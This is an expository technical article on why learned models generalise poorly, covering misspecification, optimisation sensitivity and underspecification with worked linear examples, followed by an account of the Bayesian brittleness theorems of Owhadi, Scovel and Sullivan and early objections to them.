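# Model misspecification and optimisation sensitivity as explanations for poor generalisation

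## Two reasons a learned model can generalise badly

A machine learning model generalises well when it is about as accurate on new cases as on the examples it was trained on. Many models don't generalise well, and there are two common explanations. One is *misspecification*, which means that no function the learning method could have produced matches the truth. The other is *optimisation sensitivity*, which means that the method could have produced a good function, but training produced a poor one, and the result depended on the starting point.

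Misspecification calls for a richer class of models, whereas optimisation sensitivity calls for changing the starting point, or training several times and averaging the results. It is easy to choose the wrong repair because a third condition can be mistaken for either problem. Many functions may fit the training data equally well, so that the data give no grounds for choosing among them.

A learning method can only return a function or probability distribution from its *hypothesis space*, the set of candidates available to it. For a method that fits straight lines, this space is all straight lines. For a neural network of a given size, it is every function the network can compute as its weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, vary. A model is misspecified when the true function, or the distribution that generated the data, lies outside this space, and well-specified otherwise. Jewson (2026),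 in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, leaves open whether misspecification is the fault of the data or the model. An outlier may be a bad measurement or a sign that the model lacks a component.

Training is a search through the hypothesis space. The usual method, gradient descent, starts from some set of weights and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that reduces the training error fastest. The starting weights and the order of the training examples are usually random, and a single number, the *seed*, fixes both. Optimisation sensitivity means that the trained model depends on the starting weights, data order or other small differences between runs, even when the model class and the data stay the same.

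### Three parts of the error

Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, split the error of a trained model into parts that match these ideas fairly well, though not exactly. Let E(f) be the average error of a function f over the distribution that the data come from, and consider four functions:

- f₀, the best possible predictor;
- f₁, the best predictor in the hypothesis space;
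- f₂, the member of the hypothesis space with the lowest error on the training examples;
- f₃, the function that the training algorithm actually returns.

The excess error of the trained model is then

E(f₃) − E(f₀) = [E(f₁) − E(f₀)] + [E(f₂) − E(f₁)] + [E(f₃) − E(f₂)],

averaged over random draws of the training set. The brackets hold, from left to right, the approximation error, the estimation error and the optimisation error. Approximation error is the price of a limited hypothesis space. Estimation error is the price of judging functions on a finite sample; it falls as examples accumulate and rises as the space grows. Optimisation error is the price of ending the search before it reaches the minimum.

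Bottou and Bousquet added the optimisation term because computing time is limited. In their analysis, stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights from one random example at a time, is among the worst of the methods they compare at minimising training error but among the best at reaching a low error on new data, because it processes more examples in the same time. Crude optimisation therefore does not by itself explain poor generalisation.

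In this scheme, misspecification of the function appears as approximation error. Bottou and Bousquet treat misspecification as the ordinary case because they think the best predictor is unlikely to belong to the chosen family. Optimisation sensitivity has no term of its own, and optimisation error is a poor measure of it. If every run starts from zero and stops after ten steps, the optimisation error may be large even though the runs agree perfectly. Runs can also all reach the minimum and still disagree. In the version of the scheme that Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026) use for neural networks in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, optimisation error is the gap between the training error of the returned network and the lowest training error that any network in the class attains, so two networks can both have a gap of zero and be different functions.

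All the terms also refer to one distribution, so they do not cover *distribution shift*, in which people use the model on data from a different distribution than the training data.

### A missing function or the wrong noise

A statistical model usually specifies both the typical value of y for each x and how the data scatter around it, and either can be wrong. *Models as Approximations, Part I* (Buja, Berk and colleagues, 2014) uses the term first-order misspecification when the model class doesn't contain the true function. It uses second-order misspecification when the class does contain the true function but the assumed noise is wrong, for instance because the model treats varying noise as constant.

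Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, give an example in which the models include the true function but misdescribe the noise. Each data point depends on a fair coin toss. On heads, x is uniform on [−1, 1] and y is noise around 0 with variance σ². On tails, x and y are both exactly 0. The models are polynomials in x plus noise of constant variance, so they include the true function, y = 0. The closest model has this function and a variance of σ²/2, which is too small on heads and too large on tails. A model can therefore be misspecified even when its approximation error, measured by squared error, is zero. Grünwald and van Ommen found that standard Bayesian methods on such data can predict y itself badly, in addition to getting the noise wrong.

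A Bayesian method starts from a *prior*, the probabilities it assigns to hypotheses before seeing the data, and updates them to a *posterior*. As Jewson explains, more data reduce the influence of the prior but generally don't correct misspecification. Under regularity conditions, the posterior concentrates around the member of the model class closest to the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much worse a distribution predicts the data than the true one does. This problem is milder than Bayesian brittleness, in which arbitrarily small changes to a prior and model can move a posterior conclusion across its whole possible range.

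When a learner's prior is misspecified, how well the closest hypothesis approximates the true process depends on the case. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, an introduction to an alternative theory of learning, gives two examples in which a learner assumes independent tosses of a coin with an unknown bias. If the tosses in fact alternate between heads and tails, the learner's estimate for heads settles at 1/2, a tolerable approximation that misses the pattern but gets the frequency right. If instead one head is followed by two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, the estimate never settles. It swings between about one third and two thirds, and at the end of every run it favours the side that won't appear at all in the next run.

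### Example A: a straight line and a parabola

The simplest case of a missing function needs no probability beyond averages. Let y = x² exactly, with x uniform on [−1, 1], and let the hypothesis space be the straight lines a + bx. The average of x² is 1/3, the average of x⁴ is 1/5, and the odd powers average to zero, so the average squared error of a line is

4/45 + (a − 1/3)² + b²/3.

This function is bowl-shaped, with a single minimum at a = 1/3 and b = 0. Each step of gradient descent with step size η multiplies the distance a − 1/3 by 1 − 2η and the slope b by 1 − 2η/3. For any positive η below 1, both shrink to zero, so the search converges to the constant 1/3 from any starting point. The remaining error is 4/45, about 0.089. All of it is approximation error, so no amount of data or training, and no change of random seed, would remove it. Adding an x² term to the model would allow the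 error to fall to zero.

The flat line is still meaningful. Buja and colleagues treat the least-squares fit (the one with the smallest squared error) as the best linear approximation to the true curve, and *Cellwise and Casewise Robust Multivariate Regression with Inference* (2026) recommends the same interpretation. This approximation is well defined even when the curve is not straight, but it depends on where the inputs fall, so reweighting the training data would change the line. It also varies from sample to sample, even though this example has no noise. Points at x = 0 and x = 1 give a slope of 1, while points at x = −1 and x = 0 give a slope of −1. This variation comes entirely from the data and shrinks as the sample grows. For any given sample with at least two different values of x, every seed leads to the same line.

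### Example B: two inputs that always agree

Now let the truth be in the class. The model has two inputs and predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The true rule is y = x₁, which corresponds to the weights (1, 0), but in the training data x₂ happens to be a perfect copy, so that x₁ = x₂ = y throughout. Write m for the average of x₁². The training error is

(1 − w₁ − w₂)² m.

Because the inputs are identical, this error has the same derivative with respect to w₁ and w₂, so each step of gradient descent adds the same amount to both weights. Their difference, d = w₁ − w₂, therefore keeps its initial value. With a suitable step size, their sum converges to 1, so training ends at w₁ = (1 + d)/2 and w₂ = (1 − d)/2.

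All these solutions have zero error on the training data and on any further data of the same kind. But suppose that when the model is used, x₂ becomes −x₁ while y still equals x₁. The trained model then predicts (w₁ − w₂)x₁ = d·x₁, and its average squared error is (1 − d)² m.

| Starting weights | d | Trained weights | Error after the shift, as a multiple of m |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 |
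| (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | (0.75, 0.25) | 0.25 |
| (0, 0.5) | −0.5 | (0.25, 0.75) | 2.25 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | 0 |

Training from the start at (0, 0.5) produces a model that does worse in the last column than one that always answers zero, which would score 1. No test on data like the training data could reveal this.

The result also holds with more than two inputs. *Overparameterized Nonlinear Learning* (2018) shows that in linear regression with more weights than examples, gradient descent ends at the perfect fit closest to its starting point. *Neural Network Approximation* (2020) describes the same fact in terms of components of the weights. Training leaves the component about which the data carry no information at its starting value. In example B, that component is d.

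In Example B, the error surface is a straight valley whose floor is the line w₁ + w₂ = 1, and every point on the floor is equally low. Training does not move the weights along the floor, so where a run ends depends on where it starts. This sensitivity is not chaos, in which a tiny difference between two runs grows at every step, because runs that begin close together also end close together. Nor does it come from local minima, which are hollows in the error surface from which a downhill search cannot escape.

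The error decomposition is of little use in example B. Bottou and Bousquet assume, for simplicity, that their minimisers are unique, but here every point on the valley floor qualifies as both f₁ and f₂. All three terms are zero on the training distribution. If we rewrite the decomposition for the shifted data, the approximation error is still zero, because (1, 0) is in the class. All of (1 − d)² m must then be estimation or optimisation error, and the split depends on which perfect fit we call f₂.

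### Underspecification and inductive bias

Example B is a small instance of *underspecification*, where many solutions fit the training distribution equally well but behave differently elsewhere. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller et al., 2020) introduces the idea with a system of linear equations that has more unknowns than independent equations, as in example B. The paper also gives a less artificial case, a standard epidemic model fitted to data simulated from the model itself, so that misspecification is impossible. Early in an outbreak, the number of infections grows at a rate equal to the transmission rate minus one over the duration of infectiousness. The early data determine only this difference, just as the data in example B determine only a sum. Two fits that match the early counts equally well can forecast peaks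 orders of magnitude apart, and which forecast the fitting procedure produces depends on the starting value in its search for the duration.

D'Amour and colleagues contrast underspecification with what they call structural failure, in which doing well on the training distribution requires using the wrong feature. They cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on the ink marks doctors drew around lesions they judged cancerous. The marks may reflect knowledge that is not otherwise in the image, in which case the best predictor for the training data would have to use them. This is not misspecification as defined here, because the hypothesis space may well contain a predictor that ignores ink, but training on marked images does not favour it.

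When more than one solution fits the data, the one that training finds depends on *inductive bias*, the tendency of a model class and training method to produce some fitting solutions rather than others. For gradient descent on linear models, this bias is known exactly. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) explains that a run starting with all weights at zero ends at the fitting solution with the smallest norm, meaning the smallest sum of squared weights. In example B, this is (0.5, 0.5). *On the Role of Initialization on the Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Networks* (2024) stresses that the choice of starting weights is enough to produce this result, even without a penalty on large weights in the training objective.

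*Patterns, predictions, and actions* argues that minimum-norm solutions have robustness properties which suggest good performance on new data. In example B the minimum-norm solution does poorly, predicting zero for every input after the shift, but there is still a case for it because the training data are perfectly symmetric between x₁ and x₂ and so give no reason to trust x₁ over x₂. If the truth had been y = x₂ and x₁ had flipped, the error would have been (1 + d)² m, and the start that did well in the table would have done badly. A difference of zero minimises the worst-case error over these two possibilities. To do better, the designer needs information that is not in the training set.

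### Seed variance and shared error

Suppose someone trains the model of example B many times, and that across runs d has mean 0 and variance v. The error after the shift, as a multiple of m, is (1 − d)² for a single run and 1 + v on average. An *ensemble* averages the predictions of several runs. With k independent runs, its expected error is 1 + v/k, which approaches 1 as k grows. Averaging over more seeds therefore removes the seed variance, v, but does not reduce the remaining 1, which is error that all the runs share on average. For example, if half the runs have d = 0.5 and half have d = −0.5, single runs have an error of 0.25 or 2.25, with an average of 1.25. A large ensemble has an error of about 1, which is lower than that average but higher than the error of the runs with d = 0.5.

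In example A the seed variance is zero and the shared error is 4/45, but this pattern alone does not establish misspecification. D'Amour and colleagues come close to assuming that it does when they reason that, if the fault were structural, two identically trained models would show the same defects. Disagreement between seeds does show that the starting weights or the data order matter, but seeds can also agree when the model is not misspecified. Suppose the two starting weights in example B are independent normal draws with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.01. Then about 95 runs in 100 score between 0.94 and 1.06 after the shift. Every seed fails in nearly the same way, although the class contains a perfect solution. Adding a small penalty on the squared weights drives d to zero from any start, so every run scores exactly 1.

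The same pattern occurs in neural networks. In *Position*, Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) trained an ensemble of networks on the same data from different seeds to fit a curve that oscillates steeply in one region and is smooth in another. The networks' errors were largest in the steep region, where the data had almost no noise. Their predictions stayed close together there, so the small spread would have misled anyone who took it as a sign of reliability. Jiménez and colleagues attribute the errors to regularisation, which keeps a network from fitting its training data too closely, and point out that such bias can arise even when the true function is in the hypothesis space.

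Shared error is close to what statisticians call bias, which differs from approximation error. Brown and Ali (2024), in *Bias/Variance Is Not the Same as Approximation/Estimation*, object to the habit of treating the two decompositions as equivalent. Example B illustrates the difference, since after the shift its shared error is 1 and its approximation error is 0.

Trained models also vary with the sample of data, not only with the seed. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) describes a way to measure the two sources of variation separately. The procedure is to train several models with different seeds on the full data set, then draw several new data sets from the original by sampling with replacement and train the same number of models on each. Differences between models that share a data set come from the seeds, and differences between the averages for each data set come mostly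 from the sampling. In example A with a finite sample, the procedure would find variation from the sampling and none from the seeds. In example B it would find the opposite, because any sample with a single non-zero point leads to the same valley floor.

Whether the class contained a good solution cannot be determined from either measurement. The most direct way to find out is to train the same model on data that include the new conditions. Adding any share of the shifted examples to the training set of example B, however small, gives the error a second term proportional to (1 − d)². The valley floor then slopes, and gradient descent reaches (1, 0) from every start. No such addition can work in example A, because a straight line meets a parabola in at most two points, so the error stays above zero for any inputs that take three or more values.

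## Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan on nearly identical models with opposite conclusions

In Examples A and B, training is a search that ends at a single function. An exact Bayesian calculation instead uses a formula to get from the prior to the posterior, so two people who start from the same prior, model and data must reach the same result. Researchers can therefore study the effect of a wrong model separately from that of poor training. In *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2015) showed that Bayesian brittleness can arise when the data are finely measured on a continuous scale.

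### Bayes' rule and a bag of coins

Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan start with a case in which nothing goes wrong. A bag holds 102 coins. One always lands on heads and the other 101 are fair. Someone picks a coin at random, flips it ten times and gets ten heads. How probable is it that this is the unfair coin?

Under Bayes' rule, the posterior probability of a hypothesis is proportional to its prior probability multiplied by the probability that it gives to the data. The unfair coin has a prior probability of 1/102 and gives ten heads a probability of 1. The fair coins have a prior probability of 101/102 between them and give ten heads a probability of 2⁻¹⁰, or 1/1024. Therefore

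P(unfair | ten heads) = 1/(1 + 101 × 2⁻¹⁰) ≈ 0.91.

Small mistakes do little harm here. Suppose the "fair" coins land on heads 49% of the time, but someone assumes that they are exactly fair and that the bag holds 100 coins. They will calculate a probability of 0.912, when the correct answer is 0.925. Even a large mistake about the number of coins has almost no effect after enough flips. Someone who thought the bag held a million coins would put the probability at about 0.001 after ten heads, but above 0.999 after thirty.

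The calculation is stable because the probabilities in it are fairly large, unlike those for continuous data. An error of one in a million in the probability of ten heads with a fair coin would hardly change the answer, since one in a million is small compared with 1/1024.

In the general problem, probability distributions take the place of the coins. The hypothesis space is a set of distributions μ over some space of outcomes, such as the numbers between 0 and 1, and the prior π gives probabilities to these distributions. The analyst wants to know some quantity Φ(μ), for instance the mean of μ or the probability it gives to exceeding a safety threshold. The data are n independent observations, measured to a resolution δ, so the analyst learns only that each observation lies within δ of a recorded value xᵢ. Write B for this event and μⁿ(B) for its probability under μ. The posterior value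 of Φ is

E[Φ | B] = E[Φ(μ) μⁿ(B)] / E[μⁿ(B)],

where both averages on the right are over the prior. This is a weighted average of Φ, in which a distribution counts for more if it gives the data a higher probability.

### Convergence to the closest wrong model

Jewson's point that a misspecified posterior settles on the member closest to the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence has a short derivation, which Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2018) give in the longer technical paper, *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World*. Suppose that finitely many parameters, written together as θ, index the model class, and that each member has a density f(x, θ). After n observations the posterior density of θ is proportional to

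p₀(θ) exp(n Lₙ(θ)), where Lₙ(θ) = (1/n) Σ log f(xᵢ, θ)

and p₀ is the prior density. As n grows, the average Lₙ(θ) approaches its expected value under the true distribution, L(θ). The factor n in the exponent magnifies every difference in L, so the posterior piles up where L is largest. L(θ) equals a constant minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth to f(·, θ), so its maximum, θ*, is the closest member of the class. The argument requires some regularity, a single maximum, and a prior that gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of θ*.

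If the model is well-specified, the smallest divergence is zero and θ* is the true parameter. This is part of the Bernstein–von Mises theorem. Sullivan, Owhadi and Scovel (*Brittleness and Robustness of Bayesian Inference*, 2015) credit similar results for the misspecified case to Berk, to Kleijn and van der Vaart, and to Shalizi.

The restriction to finitely many parameters matters because, with infinitely many, a posterior can converge to the wrong answer even when the prior allows for the right one. Sullivan and colleagues cite a construction by the statistician David Freedman in which the observations come from a geometric distribution with parameter 1/4 and the posterior converges to a geometric distribution with parameter 3/4. This happens without misspecification, since the true distribution belongs to the hypothesis space.

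How bad can the closest member be? Take the class of all normal distributions, with mean c and standard deviation σ, and let the truth be any distribution with mean m and standard deviation s. Up to a constant, the expected log-likelihood is

L(c, σ) = −[s² + (c − m)²]/(2σ²) − log σ.

It is largest at c = m and σ = s. With enough data, the posterior therefore concentrates on the normal distribution with the correct mean and standard deviation, whatever the shape of the true distribution. That normal distribution may still give the wrong probabilities for rare events.

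Under a normal distribution, an observation at least six standard deviations from the mean has a probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁹. Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for every distribution with a finite variance, allows a probability as high as 1/36. A distribution that puts 35/36 of its probability at the mean and 1/72 at each of the points six standard deviations away reaches this limit. If the data come from that distribution, the correct probability is about 1.4 × 10⁷ times the one that the posterior converges to.

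Owhadi and colleagues admit that the comparison is extreme, since a modest sample would show that such data are nothing like normal. They are concerned about distributions that look normal in the middle but have heavier tails. Suppose that 999 draws in 1,000 come from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and the rest from one with standard deviation 5. The mixture has a standard deviation of about 1.01, and its probability of a six-sigma event is about 2.2 × 10⁻⁴, more than 100,000 times the probability under the fitted normal distribution. Yet about four in five samples of size 1,000 would contain no such event.

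Like the flat line in Example A, the fitted normal distribution is the best member of a limited class, since no normal distribution has heavy tails.

### Theorem 1: small changes to a model

An obvious response is to use a model that is nearly right. The statistician George Box said that all models are wrong, and that the practical question is how wrong they must be to stop being useful. Answering this mathematically requires a measure of how far a model is from the truth.

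Owhadi and colleagues use two such measures. The *total variation distance* between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. Under the more lenient *Prokhorov metric*, two distributions are also close if they differ by a small shift in where the probability lies. In *When Bayesian Inference Shatters*, a plain-language account of the results, Owhadi and Scovel note that telling apart two models at a total variation distance of 10⁻⁹ would take a ridiculously large amount of data.

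The theorem starts from a model with distributions μ(θ) and a prior π₀ over them. Suppose we replace each distribution with another less than α away, for some distance α > 0, and give the replacement the original's prior probability. Π_α is the set of all priors that such replacements can produce. It includes the prior from any model that keeps the same prior on θ and changes each μ(θ) by less than α.

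The theorem has one main condition. Let B_δ(x) be the set of outcomes within δ of x. As δ shrinks to zero, the largest probability that any μ(θ) gives to any such set must also shrink to zero:

sup over x and θ of μ(θ)[B_δ(x)] → 0 as δ → 0.

The condition requires sufficiently precise data to be very improbable under every member of the class. Coin flips fail it because heads has a probability of about 1/2 however precisely the flip is observed. Normal distributions satisfy it if their standard deviations stay above some fixed minimum. If the standard deviation can be arbitrarily small, the condition fails as written, but Owhadi and colleagues remark that a weaker one is enough for large samples, namely that no distribution in the class concentrates some probability on a single point inside every one of the observed intervals.

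**Theorem 1.** For every α > 0 there is a resolution δ(α) > 0 such that, for every δ < δ(α), every sample size n and every set of recorded values x₁, …, xₙ,

inf E[Φ | B] ≤ ess inf Φ and sup E[Φ | B] ≥ ess sup Φ,

where the infimum and supremum on the left of each inequality run over the priors in Π_α. The essential infimum and supremum, written ess inf and ess sup, are the lowest and highest values that Φ takes under the original prior π₀, ignoring any set of distributions with zero prior probability.

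Thus, however small α is, the models within α of the original have posterior values that cover at least as wide a range as Φ had before any data were observed. In Sullivan and colleagues' version of the theorem, every value in this range is the exact posterior value of some model within α of the original.

Cromwell's rule is the advice to give positive prior probability to the neighbourhood of every parameter value, so as not to exclude the truth in advance. When the model is well-specified and has finitely many parameters, following this rule helps guarantee convergence to the truth. In Theorem 1 it has the opposite effect, because the prior then covers the whole class, and the range of posterior values is at least as wide as the range of Φ over that class.

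Owhadi and colleagues prove the theorem for the Prokhorov metric and note that the proof carries over to total variation if the parameter space is also compact, the model varies continuously with θ, and Φ is the probability of a fixed event. The total variation result is stronger where it applies, because it allows fewer changes to the model.

### A gap at the observed point

Owhadi and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with an example that is simple enough to work through. Let X lie between 0 and 1, and let the quantity of interest be its mean. The analyst has one observation, at 1/2, measured to within δ. Model a has a parameter θ between 0 and 1 and the density

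fᵃ(x, θ) = (1 − θ)(1 + 1/θ)(1 − x)^(1/θ) + θ(1 + 1/(1 − θ)) x^(1/(1 − θ)).

This is a mixture of one component that leans towards x = 0, with weight 1 − θ, and another that leans towards x = 1, with weight θ. Almost all the probability lies near x = 1 when θ is close to 1, and near x = 0 when θ is close to 0. The prior on θ is uniform. By symmetry, the prior mean of X is 1/2, and observing x = 1/2 leaves the mean unchanged.

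Model b is the same as model a except for a narrow gap in the density when θ is below 0.999. For these θ, the density is multiplied by 10⁻⁹ inside an interval of width δ_c centred on 1/2, and the whole density is then rescaled slightly so that the total probability is still 1. The density of model a at x = 1/2 is at most 0.75, so the gap displaces at most about 0.75 δ_c of probability. If δ_c is one millionth, the total variation distance between μᵃ(θ) and μᵇ(θ) is less than one millionth for every θ.

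If δ is small enough that the interval around the observation fits inside the gap, Bayes' rule gives each θ a weight proportional to its density at x = 1/2.

Under model a, this density averages about 0.42 over the prior. For θ between 0.999 and 1 it averages only 0.0005, because the distributions for these values put nearly all of their probability close to x = 1. The observation therefore lowers the combined probability of these values from 0.001 in the prior to about one in a million in the posterior.

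Under model b, the values of θ from 0.999 upwards keep their weight of 0.001 × 0.0005, or 5 × 10⁻⁷, while the total weight of all other values drops from 0.42 to 4.2 × 10⁻¹⁰. The top thousandth of the range therefore outweighs the rest by more than 1,000 to 1, and the posterior mean of X is about 0.998. A model c, with the gap for every θ above 0.001 instead, gives a posterior mean near 0.

| Model | Values of θ without a gap at 1/2 | Posterior probability of θ ≥ 0.999 | Posterior mean of X |
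|---|---|---|---|
| a | all | about 10⁻⁶ | 0.5 |
| b | 0.999 and above | about 0.999 | 0.998 |
| c | 0.001 and below | about 10⁻⁹ | 0.002 |

The three models make almost identical predictions about everything before the observation, but afterwards models b and c give estimates of the mean that are nearly as far apart as possible.

Total variation distance limits the absolute difference between two probabilities, but Bayes' rule depends on their ratio. With δ = 10⁻⁷ and θ = 1/2, model a gives the observation a probability of about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. Removing nearly all of that probability changes no event's probability by more than 1.5 × 10⁻⁷, but it divides the weight of θ = 1/2 by a billion. Changes that small could not have upset the coin calculation. Owhadi and Scovel therefore attribute the danger to conditioning on very improbable events. A finer measurement makes the recorded observation less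 probable, so the conclusion depends more on the model being accurate at that scale.

The proof of Theorem 1 generalises this construction. The condition on small intervals ensures that, at a fine enough resolution, every distribution in the class gives an observed interval a probability smaller than α, so removing that probability moves the distribution by no more than α. One can then push the conclusion towards a chosen value of Φ by leaving the data possible under the distributions with roughly that value and making them nearly impossible under the others.

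More data do not make this harder. The probability of n independent observations is a product, so a gap at one observed point is enough to make the whole sample improbable. A larger sample requires a deeper gap, to outweigh the additional evidence, but not a wider one, so the threshold δ(α) does not depend on n.

Theorem 1 guarantees that every data set has some neighbouring model that gives an extreme answer, but that model may differ from one data set to the next, so the theorem does not imply that a particular bad model stays bad as data accumulate. Suppose that two further observations arrive in the example, at 0.3 and 0.6. Under the same model b, the posterior probability of θ ≥ 0.999 then falls from 0.999 to about one in 700, and the posterior becomes almost the same as under model a. Someone would have to deepen the gap to get the wrong answer back. Critics and defenders of the theorem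 disagree mainly about whether an analyst should worry about a model that someone could only construct after seeing the data.

### An exact posterior with no optimiser

Each posterior in this example is the exact result of Bayes' rule for its model. The example involves no training, so the figures in the table do not depend on starting weights, a seed, or when or where a search stopped. Two analysts who used model b would both get 0.998.

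In Bayesian brittleness, the conclusion depends on the choice of model and not on how a search went, so brittleness is not a form of optimisation sensitivity. The infimum and supremum in the theorems are optimisation problems, but the mathematician uses them to find the worst model in a neighbourhood. The analyst who uses one of these models performs no such search.

This example is closer to misspecification, with one difference from the normal distribution and its missing tails. Suppose the data come from model a with θ = 1/2, so the true mean is 1/2. When δ_c is one millionth, model b is misspecified by less than one part in a million in total variation distance, yet its estimate of the mean is wrong by almost 0.5. In Example A, by contrast, the size of the error reflected how poorly a line fits a parabola. These results concern posteriors and do not by themselves imply anything about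 trained neural networks.

### Theorem 2: fixing finitely many features

Theorem 1 covers slight changes to a model in every possible direction. Theorem 2 covers the case where analysts, hoping to do better, state exactly what they believe about certain features of the unknown distribution and leave only the rest open.

Suppose again that the task is to estimate the mean of X, which lies between 0 and 1. The hypothesis space is now the set of all distributions on this interval. A complete prior over this set would require beliefs about infinitely many numbers, such as the moments (the averages of X, X², X³ and so on), but an analyst can specify beliefs about only finitely many. Let ℚ be the analyst's joint distribution for the first k moments, and let Π be the set of all priors that agree with ℚ.

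In Owhadi and colleagues' example, ℚ makes the mean q₁ uniform between 0 and 1. Given the mean, it makes the second moment uniform over its possible values, from q₁² to q₁, and so on up to the k-th moment. The expected mean is therefore 1/2 under every prior in Π. Yet once the data contain enough distinct points at a fine enough resolution, the posterior mean can lie anywhere from 0 to 1, depending on which of these priors the analyst uses. This holds however large k is, even though ℚ fixes the distribution of the mean.

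The general theorem allows any set of features. Write Ψ(μ) for the features of μ and q for a possible value of them.

**Theorem 2.** Suppose that ℚ satisfies two conditions:

- for almost every q, some distribution with features q gives at least one of the observed intervals an arbitrarily small probability;
- for every γ > 0, there is a positive probability under ℚ of a q for which some distribution with features q gives every observed interval a positive probability and has Φ within γ of its highest possible value.

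Then the supremum of the posterior value over Π is the highest value of Φ in the hypothesis space. Under the corresponding conditions, the infimum is the lowest value of Φ in that space.

Owhadi and colleagues give a short argument for why the conditions hold for the moments. Given any possible values of the first k moments, some distribution concentrated on at most k + 1 points has exactly those moments. If the data contain at least k + 2 distinct values whose intervals do not overlap, at least one interval contains none of these points, so the distribution gives the data a probability of zero. This satisfies the first condition. The second holds because mixing a small share of the observed data points into a distribution with a mean close to 1 makes the data possible while keeping the mean close to 1.

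The worst priors combine the two constructions. For most values of the moments, they use distributions under which the data are nearly impossible, but where the mean is close to 1, they use distributions under which the data are possible. This works like the gap in model b, except that the moments keep their agreed distribution.

Fixing more moments has some effect, however, on the resolution at which the problem appears. In *Brittleness of Bayesian inference and new Selberg formulas*, Owhadi and Scovel (2018) prove a quantitative version of the theorem. If ℚ is uniform over the possible values of the first k moments and there is one observation, the highest posterior mean is at least

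1 − 4e(2kδ/e)^(1/(2k + 1)).

For this formula to guarantee a value of 0.9, δ must be about 10⁻⁶ when k = 1 and about 10⁻²³ when k = 5. This lower bound does not prove that coarser measurements are safe, but it shows how much the phrase "however large k is" relies on measuring more finely as k grows. Owhadi and colleagues take the formula to suggest that brittleness disappears at a fixed resolution once there are enough moments.

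In older work on robust Bayesian methods, posterior conclusions are stable when finitely many numbers can describe everything the analyst is unsure about. Theorem 2 covers a different case, in which the analyst has specified only finitely many numbers and would need infinitely many more to describe what remains uncertain.

This is closer to underspecification than anything in Theorem 1. As in Example B, the part left free can decide the outcome. ℚ fixes only the distribution of k moments, and the rest of the prior can determine the posterior. But here the open choice is among priors that fit the analyst's stated beliefs equally well, rather than among solutions that fit the data equally well.

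### The trade-off between learning and robustness

The bad models in both theorems make the data very improbable under most hypotheses. Owhadi and colleagues examine whether one could simply forbid this, using an example in which the answer is an exact formula.

Let X again lie between 0 and 1, and let Φ(μ) be the probability that X is at least a. The analyst specifies only that the mean of μ, averaged over the prior, is m, with m smaller than a. Before any data arrive, the prior average of Φ can be at most m/a. It reaches this bound when all the probability is placed at 0 and a. Probability placed above a would use up more of the permitted mean without adding to Φ. With a = 3/4 and m = 3/8, the bound is 0.5. After finely measured data arrive, it rises to 1, whatever the data are. Statisticians call this widening of bounds after an observation *dilation*.

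Now restrict the hypothesis space. Choose a reference distribution μ₀, such as the uniform one, and a number α ≥ 1, which here is no longer a distance. Admit only distributions that give the data a probability between 1/α and α times the probability that μ₀ gives them. As δ shrinks to zero, the highest posterior value of Φ approaches

1/(1 + (1/α²)(a − m)/m),

and with a = 3/4 and m = 3/8 this is 1/(1 + 1/α²).

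The formula can be derived from a prior with only two hypotheses, each with probability 1/2. Under the first, nearly all the probability lies at a, so Φ is close to 1. Under the second, nearly all of it lies at 0, so Φ is close to 0. The average of their means is 3/8, as required. Suppose the first hypothesis gives the data the highest permitted probability, α times the reference, and the second gives the lowest, 1/α times the reference. This requires hardly any change to either distribution because the observed intervals are so narrow. The likelihood ratio is then α² in favour of the first hypothesis, so its posterior probability is α²/(1 + α²), which matches the formula.

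| α | Highest posterior value of Φ |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 0.99 |

At α = 1, every hypothesis gives the data the same probability. The posterior then equals the prior, so the conclusion is perfectly robust, but nobody can learn anything from the data. As α increases, these probabilities begin to differ between hypotheses. This makes learning possible, but it also allows a badly chosen prior to move the conclusion further. Owhadi and colleagues therefore call learning and robustness antagonistic properties.

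The bound shows that excluding distributions under which the data are nearly impossible is not enough by itself, since a factor of two in either direction already allows the answer to rise from 0.5 to 0.8. But the bound is a worst case over a very wide class of priors, because the analyst has specified only their average mean. It does not imply that a particular prior will give a misleading answer, and a more detailed statement of beliefs could exclude the two-hypothesis prior.

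The same reasoning explains an odd result about noisy measurements. Owhadi and colleagues show that adding more random noise to the observations narrows the range of posterior values. Heavy noise makes the data about equally probable under every hypothesis, so the posterior values return to the prior values. The noise removes the information in the data, and with it the disagreement that the data made possible. If one reads the range as a measure of uncertainty, worse instruments therefore appear to make the analyst more certain.

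The limit α applies to the probability of the entire data set. In practice it would be more natural to set a tolerance for each observation, so that every admissible distribution gives each observed interval a probability between 1/γ and γ times the reference value, for some γ > 1. With n observations these factors multiply. In the numerical example, the highest posterior value becomes

1/(1 + γ^(−2n)),

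which approaches 1 exponentially fast as the data accumulate. Even if the tolerance is only 1% per observation, the bound is about 0.88 after 100 observations and above 0.99 after 250.

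## Objections to the brittleness theorems and ways to restore robustness

Critics of the brittleness theorems mostly accept the proofs but doubt that an analyst needs to worry about models like model b, whose gap is exactly where the observation fell.

### Models built around the data

Wallstrom and Higdon (2013), in *Is Bayesian inference "brittle"?*, make the point with an example whose sensible answer is obvious. Each θ between 0 and 1 gives a beta distribution, a smooth distribution on the same interval, with mean θ, and the prior on θ is uniform. Four observations drawn with θ = 0.30 were 0.15, 0.20, 0.28 and 0.40, which give a posterior mean of 0.26 for θ. Setting the density to zero in tiny neighbourhoods of these four points for every θ below 0.99 raises the posterior mean above 0.99, even though the probability of four observations of at most 0.40 is about 10⁻³⁸ when θ = 0.99.

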